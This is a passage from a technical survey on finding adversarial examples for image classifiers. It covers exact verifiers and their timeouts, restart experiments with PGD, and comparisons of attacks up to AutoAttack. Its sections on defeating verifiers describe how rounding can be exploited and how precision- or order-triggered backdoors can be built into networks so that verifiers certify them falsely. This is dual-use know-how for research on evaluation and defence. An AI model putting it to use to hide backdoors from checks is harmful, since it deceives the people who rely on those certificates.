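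On the one-dimensional model, descent from 0 gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the minimum adversarial radius. Querying the solver at radius 0.25 returns an adversarial point between 0.2 and 0.25, on the side of the kink that descent never reached. The next query, at 0.125, proves that no adversarial point lies within that radius. After at most nine queries, the interval known to contain the minimum radius of 0.2 is shorter than 0.001.

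Each query can take a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used a classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 24 neurons, and ran 90 searches per setting, from each of ten images to each of nine wrong classes. For the ordinarily trained network, 38 of the L∞ searches finished, but only 6 of the L1 searches did. L1 distance is a sum of absolute values, and they wrote each absolute value as |t| = ReLU(2t) − t, which added a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. The L1 searches also started from larger distances, so they needed more queries.

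### What a timed-out run still yields

A search that times out can still bound the minimal perturbation. If Reluplex has proved that no adversarial example exists within a radius of 0.125 and has found one at 0.22, the minimal perturbation lies between those distances. For their timed-out searches, Carlini and colleagues reported the smallest adversarial distance found, which, like any attack result, is not proven to be minimal. If the first query times out, this is the distance that the Carlini–Wagner attack had already reached.

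Branch and bound also leaves a lower and an upper bound on the margin if it stops early. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound positive, the solver has not determined whether an adversarial example exists. But it has already ruled out some cases, so any adversarial example must be in one of those that remain.

When a solver times out on some images in a test set, robust accuracy is known only to within a range. Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers, trained to be easy to certify, on which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images. The worst case was a wide convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 2/255. The solver certified 60.28% of the images and timed out on 14.33%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. For the narrower network at 8/255, the range is much smaller, from 35.49%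 to 36.83%.

### Global search with and without a certificate

Solvers that split on neurons need access to the weights. A method that only evaluates the margin can also prove a global minimum if it is given a Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance. If the margin at a point is g, the margin within distance r of that point is at least g − Kr, so evaluating enough points gives a lower bound over the whole budget.

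In the one-dimensional model, the Lipschitz constant K is 12. The margin is 0.4 at one end of the budget and −1.2 at the other, so it cannot fall below −4 anywhere between them. This lower bound is lowest at x ≈ 0.07, and evaluating the margin there raises the bound to about −1.43. Further evaluations bring it as close to −1.2 as the attacker likes. This method is also branch and bound, but it computes its bounds from the Lipschitz constant instead of the relaxation.

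The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. With an L∞ budget of ε, a uniform grid that determines the minimum to within η needs about Kε/η points per coordinate. For η = 0.1, that is 36 points in one dimension and about 4 × 10¹⁵ in the ten-coordinate model. An adaptive search skips many of these points but still needs too many for images with thousands of pixels.

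The value of K must also be proved. An attacker who estimates it from slopes near the clean input of the one-dimensional model gets 2. The margin at 0 is 1, so this estimate gives a false "certificate" of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 for a budget of 0.3. The estimate fails because of the same kink that made descent fail.

Evolutionary algorithms and Bayesian optimisers are also called global, in a weaker sense. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate inputs, changes them at random and retains the better ones. If the probability of sampling each region of the budget stays above some positive value, and the algorithm always keeps its best point, its result converges to the global minimum with probability 1. This guarantee is only asymptotic, and random restarts have it too. A Bayesian optimiser fits a statistical model to the objective values computed so far and uses it to choose the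 next input. Its convergence theorems require the objective to satisfy the model's assumptions, and its error bars are not lower bounds on the margin.

SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, bases its verdicts on such a search. It evaluates the network at evenly spread points, refines the most promising ones with a particle swarm and a local optimiser, and declares that a property holds if the outputs it has computed stay clear of a violation. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". All of its answers counted as correct on 32 problems with two inputs, but two were wrong on 21 problems about image generators with five inputs.

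### The largest networks solved

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved that the property held in all 18 problems about it. The perturbations ranged from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. Each proof applies to a fixed perturbation budget and does not give the minimal perturbation.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, as the results of Ladner and colleagues for α,β-CROWN show:

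| Network | Parameters | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| Two residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Two small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |

The last three rows had a limit of 100 seconds per problem, while VGG16 had about 20 minutes. The designers of those three benchmarks had also removed problems that a simple bound could settle. Even so, the transformers are much harder than VGG16 despite being about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty depends on how many neurons the perturbation can switch and how loose the relaxation becomes. Transformers also contain operations, such as softmax, that are not piecewise linear. By contrast, several tools settled every problem for a family of networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two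 inputs.

### What the proof leaves out

A completed proof covers one network, one clean input, one norm and one budget. A proof for an L∞ budget of 1/255 does not rule out an adversarial example at 2/255, or one made by rotating the image slightly. The proof also assumes exact real arithmetic, but both the solver and the network use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation.

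Jia and Rinard exploited this against MIPVerify on robust classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took an image that MIPVerify had verified as robust and adjusted its brightness until the verdict was about to flip, to within a factor of 10⁻⁷. The lowest margin the solver found was then barely above zero. They took the allowed image with that margin from the solver and changed its pixels at random by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, keeping the changes that lowered the margin computed by PyTorch. This produced images within the budget that the network misclassified when run in PyTorch, although MIPVerify had ruled out any such images. The attack has to target each of PyTorch's convolution implementations separately because their rounding errors differ.

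For an ordinary network, rounding errors can make a solver's result wrong for inputs whose lowest margin is about the size of the error. A solver could require a slightly larger margin before certifying an input as robust, but the extra margin has to be a proven bound on the rounding error, and Jia and Rinard warn that tuning a parameter does not provide one. An attacker who also chooses the weights can make rounding errors as large as they want.

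Zombori and colleagues showed this in 2021 with a network designed to cause numerical errors inside the verifier's optimiser. A typical optimiser accepts a binary variable of 0.00001 as zero. If a neuron has u = 1,000,000, the inequality y ≤ u·a then allows an output of 10 from a neuron that is supposed to be off. An error in this direction produces a false counterexample, which a single run of the network exposes. The opposite error, in which the solver discards a case that contains an adversarial example, is more dangerous because no run of the network will reveal it. When Szász and colleagues repeated the 2021 attack, MIPVerify and two other solvers missed the hidden behaviour, while verifiers that used careful bound propagation detected it.

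Szász and colleagues then built networks that defeat bound propagation too. Their attack works even if the verifier handles its own rounding perfectly, because rounding in the deployed network makes it compute a different function than it would in exact arithmetic. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in exact arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic when evaluated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. A neuron that computes this sum can therefore detect the precision and switch on a backdoor. One of their digit classifiers was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Other versions detect the order of the additions, which can differ between processors, libraries and batch sizes.

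All eight verifiers tested missed both the precision backdoor and the hardest of the order backdoors. None of the eight test environments triggered that order backdoor, so this failure is possible but was not observed. Bound propagation would be safe if it used exactly the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network, but this requires that these never vary in deployment.

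An alternative is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. This is much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight software verifiers on 912 tasks. The most successful configuration gave 375 correct verdicts and 69 incorrect ones. Two of ESBMC's three configurations gave no incorrect verdicts, but neither settled more than 162 tasks.

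### Which counterexamples count

Rounding also makes it harder to decide which solver is right when two disagree. Earlier editions of the competition accepted a counterexample if it violated the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. One solver could correctly prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, while another received credit for one just outside it.

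The organisers changed the rule for 2026. They now check the input against the original constraints with no tolerance, then run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the outputs also meet the constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any claim of robustness. If they meet the constraints only to within 10⁻⁴, the counterexample goes into a separate class. The solver that submitted it still gets full points, but it does not count against solvers that gave the opposite answer.

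For example, the one-dimensional model is robust for a budget of 0.199995, because its lowest margin within that budget is 0.00006, at the right-hand edge. The point 0.200005 has a negative margin but lies 0.00001 outside the budget. An input tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would have admitted this point, but the new rule rejects it. The edge point is allowed, and its margin is within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, so it falls into the separate class.

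Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the fixed environment also rounds its results, and another environment might classify a borderline point differently. The rule is also one-sided, because a solver must produce any adversarial example it reports but need not support a verdict of robustness with a proof that others can check. That verdict stands unless someone finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties held and received full credit, whereas α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verdicts.

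Confidence in a "robust" verdict therefore depends on the solver's code. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was built over two months with an AI coding assistant. It settled 3,108 problems with no recorded errors, while α,β-CROWN had one error, which occurred on a benchmark with planted counterexamples. Some solvers can already write out their proofs for an independent program to check, and the organisers aim to require such proofs in the longer term.

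## Experiments that repeat one attack from many starting points

Exact solvers time out on many image classifiers, so researchers also study the search problem by experiment. They choose one attack and one input, run the attack from many random starts, and record the final value of each run. If these values differ widely, the result of a single run depends heavily on its starting point. If they are similar, more restarts of the same attack will probably gain little. The global minimum may still be lower than any of them, because they all come from the same attack.

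### 100,000 starts per image

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They started it from 100,000 uniformly random points in the L∞ ball around each image and continued each run until the loss levelled off. They attacked an ordinarily trained network and one trained on adversarial examples. The final losses for each image lay close together on both networks, with no outliers.

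The end points themselves were far apart. The distance between two of them was about the same as between two random points in the ball, and the angle was close to 90°. On the straight line from one end point to another, the loss fell by a constant factor in the middle, although it stayed well above the loss at a random point. PGD had apparently found many separate maxima of similar height. (A high loss corresponds to a low margin, so these play the part of local minimisers.)

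Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, so a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. They compared this kind of robustness to security in cryptography, which is defined against attackers with limited computing power. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist.

Even a small spread in the final losses matters if some runs end just short of the decision boundary and others just past it. The robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had these accuracies under PGD with a budget of 0.3:

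| Steps per run | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Using 20 starts lowered the accuracy by 2.8 points with short runs and 2.5 with long ones.

### What a tight cluster can hide

By the rule of three, 100,000 failed starts are still consistent with a better basin that a random start hits with a probability of up to 0.003%. The tight cluster of results does not rule one out either, because one would expect clustering in high dimensions whether or not a better minimum exists. An example is the ten-coordinate toy model extended to 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Each coordinate of a random start ends on the wrong side with probability 2/3, independently of the others, and the final margin depends only on how many do. The margin averages 1.07 with a standard deviation of 0.014. All 100,000 runs would probably end between 1.0 and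 1.13, but the global minimum is just below zero, nearly 80 standard deviations below the average.

The toy model also reproduces most of the geometry that Mądry and colleagues observed. Two end points differ in about four-ninths of their coordinates, which puts them 1.6 times as far apart as two random points in the box, at an angle of about 84°. The margin is higher on the line between them than at either end. However, halfway along this line the toy margin is barely better for the attacker than at a random point, which doesn't match the observations. Real networks also don't split into independent coordinates, so the toy model is no evidence that they have a much lower minimum than the runs found. But if they had one, the results of the 100,000 runs could still look much the same.

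### Different end points with only one minimum

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, instead use the variety of end points to argue that the attack problem has many local optima. They run a randomised local search on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, using only the class probabilities. They propose adversarial attacks as test problems for global optimisers because the usual benchmark suites have at most about 1,000 dimensions.

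The search always begins with a perturbation of zero. At each step, it picks a pixel value at random, raises it by a fixed amount, and keeps the change if the objective does not get worse. The objective is higher when the correct class has a lower probability, and it subtracts α times the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. The search stops at the first misclassification. A second phase then reduces each changed value in turn as far as possible while keeping the image misclassified.

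Since the starting point never varies, runs differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices. It is unclear how many seeds Zarzecki and Arabas used, because they report 1,000 per image in the text, 100 runs in one figure caption, and both numbers in another. Runs with different seeds changed different pixels, and for many images the final objective and the size of the perturbation varied too. Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the problem has many local optima, since a local method reached many different end points.

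That conclusion does not follow, because this search can stop at points that are not local optima. Suppose an image has two pixels, both 0 at the clean input, and the margin is 1 − a − b. Every increase lowers the margin, so with a small enough α the search accepts every step. With steps of 0.1, it stops after ten, when a + b reaches 1 (counting a tie as an error). It may end at (0.7, 0.3) or (0.4, 0.6), depending on which pixel it picked at each step, and the second phase cannot reduce either value. Only about a quarter of runs end at (0.5, 0.5), which is the minimal L2 perturbation and, because this minimum-norm problem is convex, the only local minimiser. From (0.7, 0.3), lowering a and raising b by the same small amount gives a smaller perturbation that still causes an error, but the search never tries such a move.

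A fairer test would continue from each end point with a method that can move in any direction, and check whether the results stay apart. The line test of Mądry and colleagues would also help. The true minimum lies halfway between (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so these two end points are not in separate basins. Zarzecki and Arabas may well be right that image classifiers have many local optima, but their experiment does not establish it.

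Even true optima can lie at different points while having the same value. Liang, Liang and colleagues point out in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* that researchers usually set the budget well above the minimal radius. If the objective only records whether the model makes an error, the problem then has infinitely many global solutions. For example, in the one-dimensional model with a budget of 0.3, every point between 0.2 and 0.3 is a global solution. The minimum-norm problem can also have several solutions, but they all have the same size, so the minimal radius does not depend on which one the attacker finds.

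The solution an attack returns depends on its design. Liang and colleagues compared perturbations by the ratio of their L1 norm to their L2 norm, which is higher when the change is spread over more pixels. On 500 ImageNet images, the ratio varied with the attack's norm, loss and solver. PWCF, a general-purpose constrained solver, produced a wider range of ratios than Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adds momentum and halves its step size when progress stalls.

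Liang and colleagues therefore recommend combining several solvers when estimating robust accuracy, and suspect that even this may not cover every pattern. Even many restarts of one attack could all share its preference for certain patterns. But they compared losses and solvers at a fixed budget on an undefended network, where every attack succeeded, so the different patterns did not affect the success rate. They would affect it only on inputs where one kind of perturbation works and another fails.

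### Populations of candidates

Zarzecki and Arabas also tested seven global optimisers, including an evolutionary algorithm and four versions of differential evolution, which creates new candidates by adding differences between existing ones. Each method used a population of 500 perturbations and ran for up to 500 iterations, so a run took at most about 250,000 evaluations. The ranges below cover all seven methods.

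| L∞ budget | CIFAR-10, α = 0 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | ImageNet, α = 0 | ImageNet, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0–2.6% | 0–3.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.3–28.6% | 26.0–61.0% | 10–60% | 50–90% |
| 0.2 | 10.4–59.7% | 53.2–97.4% | 15–100% | 85–100% |

In Zarzecki and Arabas's results, only 10 of the 35 combinations of method and α fool the CIFAR-10 classifier on the majority of images at a budget of 0.1, although they write that most methods do so at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

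When α was zero, nearly all the successes came at the first count, which suggests that the random starting population already contained them and the search added almost nothing. This is odd, because with α = 0 the objective rewards only a lower probability for the correct class, which is what the attack needs. Zarzecki and Arabas think a moderate penalty helps by pulling the population towards smaller perturbations that cross the boundary. A fault in the set-up also seems possible.

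Each method ran 100 times per image, which could have shown how much the outcome depends on the starting population. But the success rates are all multiples of 1/77 for CIFAR-10 and 1/20 for ImageNet, as if each image counted only once, so they don't show how often runs on the same image had different outcomes.

The failures at 0.01 are weak evidence that no adversarial examples exist there. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report that PGD typically needed only three steps to fool an undefended ImageNet network at a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. The network and budget differ from those of Zarzecki and Arabas, but gradients evidently help far more in 150,528 dimensions than a global search that doesn't use them.

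### New starts or new directions

An attacker with 500 gradient steps to spend can divide them among several starts or use them all in one run. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, compared the two for an attack of their own. At each step, it computes

s = ∇f + β · (previous s)

where f is the objective to be maximised and β depends on how the gradient has changed. It then moves along the sign of s. A large β, positive or negative, can take the search in a very different direction from the gradient.

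The experiment covered 64 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to be robust. On the 42 CIFAR-10 models, the attack success rates of five 100-step runs and one 500-step run never differed by more than 0.45 points. Each approach did better on 20 models, and they tied on the other two. On CIFAR-100, the short runs did better on 14 of 17 models, by at most 0.18 points.

Yamamura and colleagues conclude that the diversity of their search comes from the update direction and not from random starting points. Changes in the target class support this. The highest-scoring wrong class changed at least once during their attack's search for 42.47% of inputs, compared with 1.36% for APGD. Among the images on which only their attack succeeded, its final target class differed from APGD's in 96.14% of cases. A single run can therefore cover some of the classes that the MultiTargeted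 attack covers by aiming each run at a different one.

A further experiment suggests that new directions and new starts are less different than they seem. On the model where the new attack had its largest advantage, Yamamura and colleagues switched between conjugate and ordinary gradient directions partway through each run:

| Directions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient throughout (APGD) | 49.67% |
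| Ordinary gradient for the largest steps, then conjugate | 50.85% |
| Conjugate for the largest steps, then ordinary gradient | 55.77% |
| Conjugate throughout | 55.77% |

Almost all the benefit of the conjugate directions came during the phase with the largest steps. These steps have size 2ε, the full width of the budget, so each one moves every pixel to one end of its allowed range. The attack therefore jumps between corners of the box, much like trying new starting points, except that the gradients determine them.

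Large steps also make random starts less diverse than they look. If the gradient has the same signs at two starting points, the first step moves both to the same corner, however far apart they were.

The long run and the short runs may have fooled different images, even though their success rates were equal. Yamamura and colleagues don't report APGD's success rate in a single 500-step run, which would show whether restarts matter more for an attack that follows the gradient closely. They do plot its average loss over 1,000 steps, and the loss improves little towards the end.

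Successive conjugate directions can also be similar. According to *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, the average size of β, the weight on the previous direction, reached about 500 in some iterations. The previous direction then outweighs the new gradient in most coordinates, so the gradient has little effect on the signs of the new direction. The paper proposes a rescaled version that makes consecutive points differ more.

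### Diminishing returns

Running fixed-step PGD for more steps eventually stops helping. Each point depends only on the one before it, so if the attack returns to a point it has already visited, it repeats the same cycle forever. Doldo and colleagues stop the attack when they detect such a cycle. On four of their seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, runs that failed to fool the network stopped after an average of about 35 to 44 steps.

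Instead of stopping, the attack can jump to a new random point and use the remaining steps there. With 500 steps per image, this would allow roughly a dozen starts on those four models. The jumps lowered robust accuracy by 0.25 to 0.34 percentage points compared with a single start. On two other models, PGD rarely cycled even within 1,000 steps, so there were few jumps, and accuracy changed by at most 0.03 points. Without jumps, doubling the limit from 500 to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy by at most 0.09 points on any of the seven models.

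In other recent measurements, a few restarts also added little, at least for comparing models. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) used ten-step PGD to rank 20 encoders (networks that turn an input into a list of features). The rankings from one and five restarts had a correlation above 0.97. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per input raised PGD's success rate, but networks with differential attention, a variant of the attention mechanism used in transformers, remained at least as vulnerable as those with standard attention.

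*MemLoss* (2025) reports that more steps or restarts lowered the robust accuracy of its CIFAR-10 model only slightly. It concludes that the attack was close to its full strength and that the model did not suffer from gradient obfuscation, a defect that makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The small drop is weak evidence for either claim, because extra restarts also change little when the gradients mislead PGD from almost every start. Some defences, such as logit pairing, were broken only when attackers used far more steps and restarts than the original evaluation.

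An attack's curve may flatten even when other attacks would succeed on more inputs, as the results of Doldo and colleagues show. They compared PGD, run for up to 1,000 steps from a single start, with the larger ensemble of attacks that RobustBench uses. The robust accuracies differed by at most 1 percentage point on all but one of the ImageNet models, but by up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. A gap of several points is many times larger than any gain from their random jumps.

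## Experiments that compare attacks with one another

When two attacks search for the smallest perturbation of the same input, the smaller result proves that the larger one is not the minimum, but it doesn't show how far the smaller one is from the minimum. For example, if one attack on the one-dimensional model returns 0.5 and another returns 0.45, the second result is better, but the minimal perturbation is 0.2.

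The result also depends on how fairly the attacks were compared. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) complain that each new attack beats its predecessors in the paper that introduces it, where the researchers choose the networks, settings and amount of computation. Two comparisons of trust-region attacks from 2018 and 2019 show how much these choices affect the result.

### Trust-region attacks against established ones

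Yao and colleagues compared their attack, which is gradient descent with an adaptive step length, with the Carlini–Wagner attack. They measured each perturbation as a percentage of the length of the image vector. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 perturbations were nearly equal, for instance 0.66% against 0.62% for Carlini–Wagner on a residual network. On ImageNet, the adaptive trust-region attack had the smaller average on every network but the larger maximum:

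| ImageNet network | Carlini–Wagner, average | Trust region, average | Carlini–Wagner, largest | Trust region, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.31% | 0.18% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| VGG16 | 0.16% | 0.12% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.19% | 0.14% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.20% | 0.13% | 1.5% | 1.7% |

These numbers imply that neither attack reliably found the smallest perturbation. On VGG16, no Carlini–Wagner perturbation exceeded 1.1%. If that attack succeeded on the image where the trust-region attack needed 3.8%, the trust-region perturbation was more than three times the minimum size. But the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were on average about a third larger than the trust-region ones, so many of them were not minimal either.

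The trust-region attack's main advantage was speed, as it ran up to 37.5 times faster than the Carlini–Wagner attack. On ResNet-50, it took 1.02 seconds per image instead of 27.04. Yao and colleagues used the same networks and hardware for both attacks but did not give them equal time. They took the Carlini–Wagner attack from a public library, and its running time depends on how many steps and penalty weights it tries. A shorter Carlini–Wagner run would have reduced the speed advantage but might have produced larger perturbations.

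Second-order steps, which also use the curvature of the objective, helped only a little. Yao and colleagues tested them on two CIFAR-10 networks with smooth activation functions, with the trust-region radius fixed at 1. After three steps, the accuracy of an AlexNet variant was 10.73% with second-order steps and 12.45% with first-order steps. After ten steps, it was 0.44% and 0.46%, respectively. On the other network, the second-order attack was slightly worse after the first step, although Yao and colleagues write that it was better at every iteration. Each second-order step also takes much more computation. On the AlexNet variant, a fourth first-order step lowered accuracy to 5.53%, well below the 10.73% reached with three second-order steps.

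Brendel and colleagues compared their boundary-following attack with others more carefully. They used 1,000 images per network and ran each attack five times per setting, trying 96 settings for the Carlini–Wagner attack and fewer for the rest. The table gives some of the results. DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm) is a minimum-norm attack that takes gradient steps of a controlled length and adjusts the size of the perturbation separately.

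| Network | Measure | Established attacks | Boundary-following attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | median L2 perturbation | Carlini–Wagner 3.24, DDN 1.59 | 1.15 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | median L2 perturbation | Carlini–Wagner 0.75, DDN 0.73 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | median L2 perturbation | Carlini–Wagner 0.14, DDN 0.24 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.0006 | PGD 51.0%, PGD with Adam 50.2% | 37.0% |

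Mądry and colleagues trained the MNIST network to resist L∞ attacks. The true median for this network is at most 1.15, so the Carlini–Wagner attack overestimated it by a factor of at least 2.8, even after extensive tuning, and DDN by a factor of at least 1.4. On the CIFAR-10 network, all three attacks were within about 4% of one another. They may all have been close to the minimum, or they may all have missed the same smaller perturbations.

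Brendel and colleagues attribute their attack's reliability to its path, which stays near the decision boundary, where gradients tend to be informative. An attack that starts at the clean input may first have to cross a region where gradients are uninformative. This explanation seems plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the path, since the attacks also differ in their starting points and objectives.

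Brendel and colleagues also measured how much repeated runs help. Their baseline was the best result from eight settings with five runs each. Using one setting with five runs made the result about 4% worse than the baseline, and using one setting with one run made it 15% to 19% worse. PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack lost similar amounts. Repetition therefore mattered more than tuning here, provided that the one setting was good. Changing the trust-region radius by a factor of 100 made their attack less than 15% worse, whereas changing the Carlini–Wagner step size by a factor of ten made that attack almost 50% worse.

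Five runs helped more here than restarts usually do in tests of PGD at a fixed budget. This is probably in part because slightly smaller perturbations lower the median distance, but they raise the success rate only if they bring more images within the budget.

### A search over affine pieces

An exact search would have to solve an optimization problem on every affine piece of a ReLU network, and there are far too many pieces. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) therefore solves the problem on only a few hundred, chosen partly at random.

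For each of several wrong classes, the attack takes the closest training image that the network assigns to that class. A binary search between this image and the clean input x finds a point just across the decision boundary. The attack then repeats these steps, up to 500 times per starting point:

1. Draw a random point near the best adversarial example found so far, usually on the side that faces x.
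2. Record which neurons are on at this point, which identifies its piece. If the attack has already solved that piece, skip it.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest perturbation of x that causes an error within the piece. For the L2 norm, this is a quadratic programme for each wrong class.
4. Keep the result if it is smaller than the best so far.

The attack can often abandon a piece early. Its solver works on the dual problem, which gives a lower bound on the size of any successful perturbation in the piece. Once this bound exceeds the size of the smallest successful perturbation found so far, the piece cannot contain a smaller one. Branch and bound discards cases by the same rule, but this attack never rules out the pieces it doesn't visit.

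The attack can therefore still end in the wrong place. If the closest misclassified training example for the one-dimensional model is at −0.6, the binary search ends at −0.5. The attack never draws points farther from the current adversarial example than the clean input is, so it only tries points between −1 and 0. These all lie on the left-hand piece, so the attack returns 0.5.

On real networks, it did better than the other attacks. Croce and colleagues used three datasets (MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10), three networks per dataset, five L2 budgets per network and 500 test images. For each network and budget, they compared the robust accuracy measured with each attack to the lowest measured with any of them. The table gives the largest overestimates, in percentage points. DeepFool, the fastest attack, treats the network as linear around the current point and steps towards the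 estimated boundary.

| Attack | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1 start | 78.0 | 16.0 | 22.8 |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 50.4 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 100,000 steps | 61.2 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| DeepFool | 90.0 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Search over affine pieces | 5.0 | 0 | 1.4 |

Every established attack overestimated robust accuracy by at least 50 percentage points in some case, and all of these cases involve the MNIST classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against L∞ attacks. With an L2 budget of 2.0, the classifier's accuracy was 53.6% under PGD with 10,000 starts, 64.4% under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 3.2% under the search over pieces.

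So for at least half the images, all 10,000 random starts failed although an adversarial example existed within the budget. By the rule of three, one start on such an image probably succeeds less than 0.03% of the time. This trained network shows the same failure as the ten-coordinate toy model, though the cause may differ. Each PGD run took only 40 steps and followed the gradient of cross-entropy, so the failures could come from uninformative gradients as well as from small basins.

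The new attack and the boundary-following attack of Brendel and colleagues find perturbations of similar size for this kind of network. The new attack's search over pieces left an accuracy of 73.6% at a budget of 1.0 and 25.8% at 1.5, so its median perturbation lies between 1.0 and 1.5. Brendel and colleagues found a median of 1.15. The agreement is encouraging, but both attacks start from images of another class, so they may miss the same adversarial examples.

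The attacks did not use equal computation in this comparison either. For 500 CIFAR-10 images, the search over pieces took 150 hours on one graphics processor. The Carlini–Wagner attack took 55 hours, and PGD took about 18 hours for each budget, or 90 for all five. The advantage of the search over pieces also shrank on larger networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with 2.9 million neurons, it differed from PGD with 1,000 starts by at most 3 points, measured on only 100 test images.

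PGD was sometimes the stronger attack. On the MNIST network trained against L2 attacks, at a budget of 2.5, PGD with 10,000 starts reduced accuracy to 36.6%, while the search over pieces reduced it to 41.6%.

### Using a solver's bounds without finishing the proof

Huan Zhang and colleagues proposed an alternative to random sampling, which is a crude way to choose pieces, in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022). Their attack splits the problem on individual neurons, as an exact solver does, and uses fast bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the margin for each case. An exact solver has to keep every case it cannot rule out, but this attack uses beam search, which keeps a limited number of the most promising cases and drops the others without ruling them out.

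In the one-dimensional model with a budget of 0.3, the bound is lower when the neuron is on, so the attack would search that case first and find the adversarial example at +0.3. The bounds are a less reliable guide in a deep network, where a case can have a very negative bound only because its relaxation is loose. The attack may then search a case that contains no adversarial example and drop one that does.

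The attack also uses candidates that nearly succeeded in attacks that need less computation. It fixes the on-off states of many neurons to match these candidates and searches over the rest, which gets it deep into the tree quickly. Zhang and colleagues report that their method found adversarial examples where attacks that search the input space had failed, and that it outperformed general mixed-integer solvers while using less computation.

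### AutoAttack

Even a large combination of attacks can miss many adversarial examples. According to Croce and colleagues, earlier researchers had tried 11 attacks on the same MNIST network at an L2 budget of 1.5. Taking the best result for each image, they could not get accuracy below 35%, almost ten percentage points above what the search over pieces later achieved.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022), Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues describe three of the attacks as using gradients and one as not. Two of the gradient attacks are versions of APGD, a variant of PGD that adapts its step size, with different loss functions. The third is Croce and Hein's minimum-norm attack, which repeatedly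 projects onto a linear estimate of the decision boundary while staying close to the clean input. The fourth attack, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help.

One version of APGD maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises the difference of logits ratio,

−g(x) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎)

where g is the margin and f₍₁₎ and f₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest class scores. The division makes the loss independent of the scale of the scores. Suppose that a defence multiplies all scores by 100 and a margin of 10 becomes 1,000. The predicted classes are the same as before, but the gradient of cross-entropy is now so small that it rounds to zero, and PGD stops moving. The ratio has the same value and gradient as before.

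AutoAttack requires no choice of step size, so someone evaluating a defence sets only the number of iterations. This removes a common source of weak evaluations and makes results from different papers comparable, which helps explain why AutoAttack became the standard. Croce and Hein tested it on more than 50 published models and, in all cases but one, obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. RobustBench then adopted it for its public ranking.

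The fixed settings are also a limitation, as Liang and colleagues showed with longer runs. A defence may also interfere with all four attacks and still be vulnerable to an attack designed against it.

### A common budget for a hundred implementations

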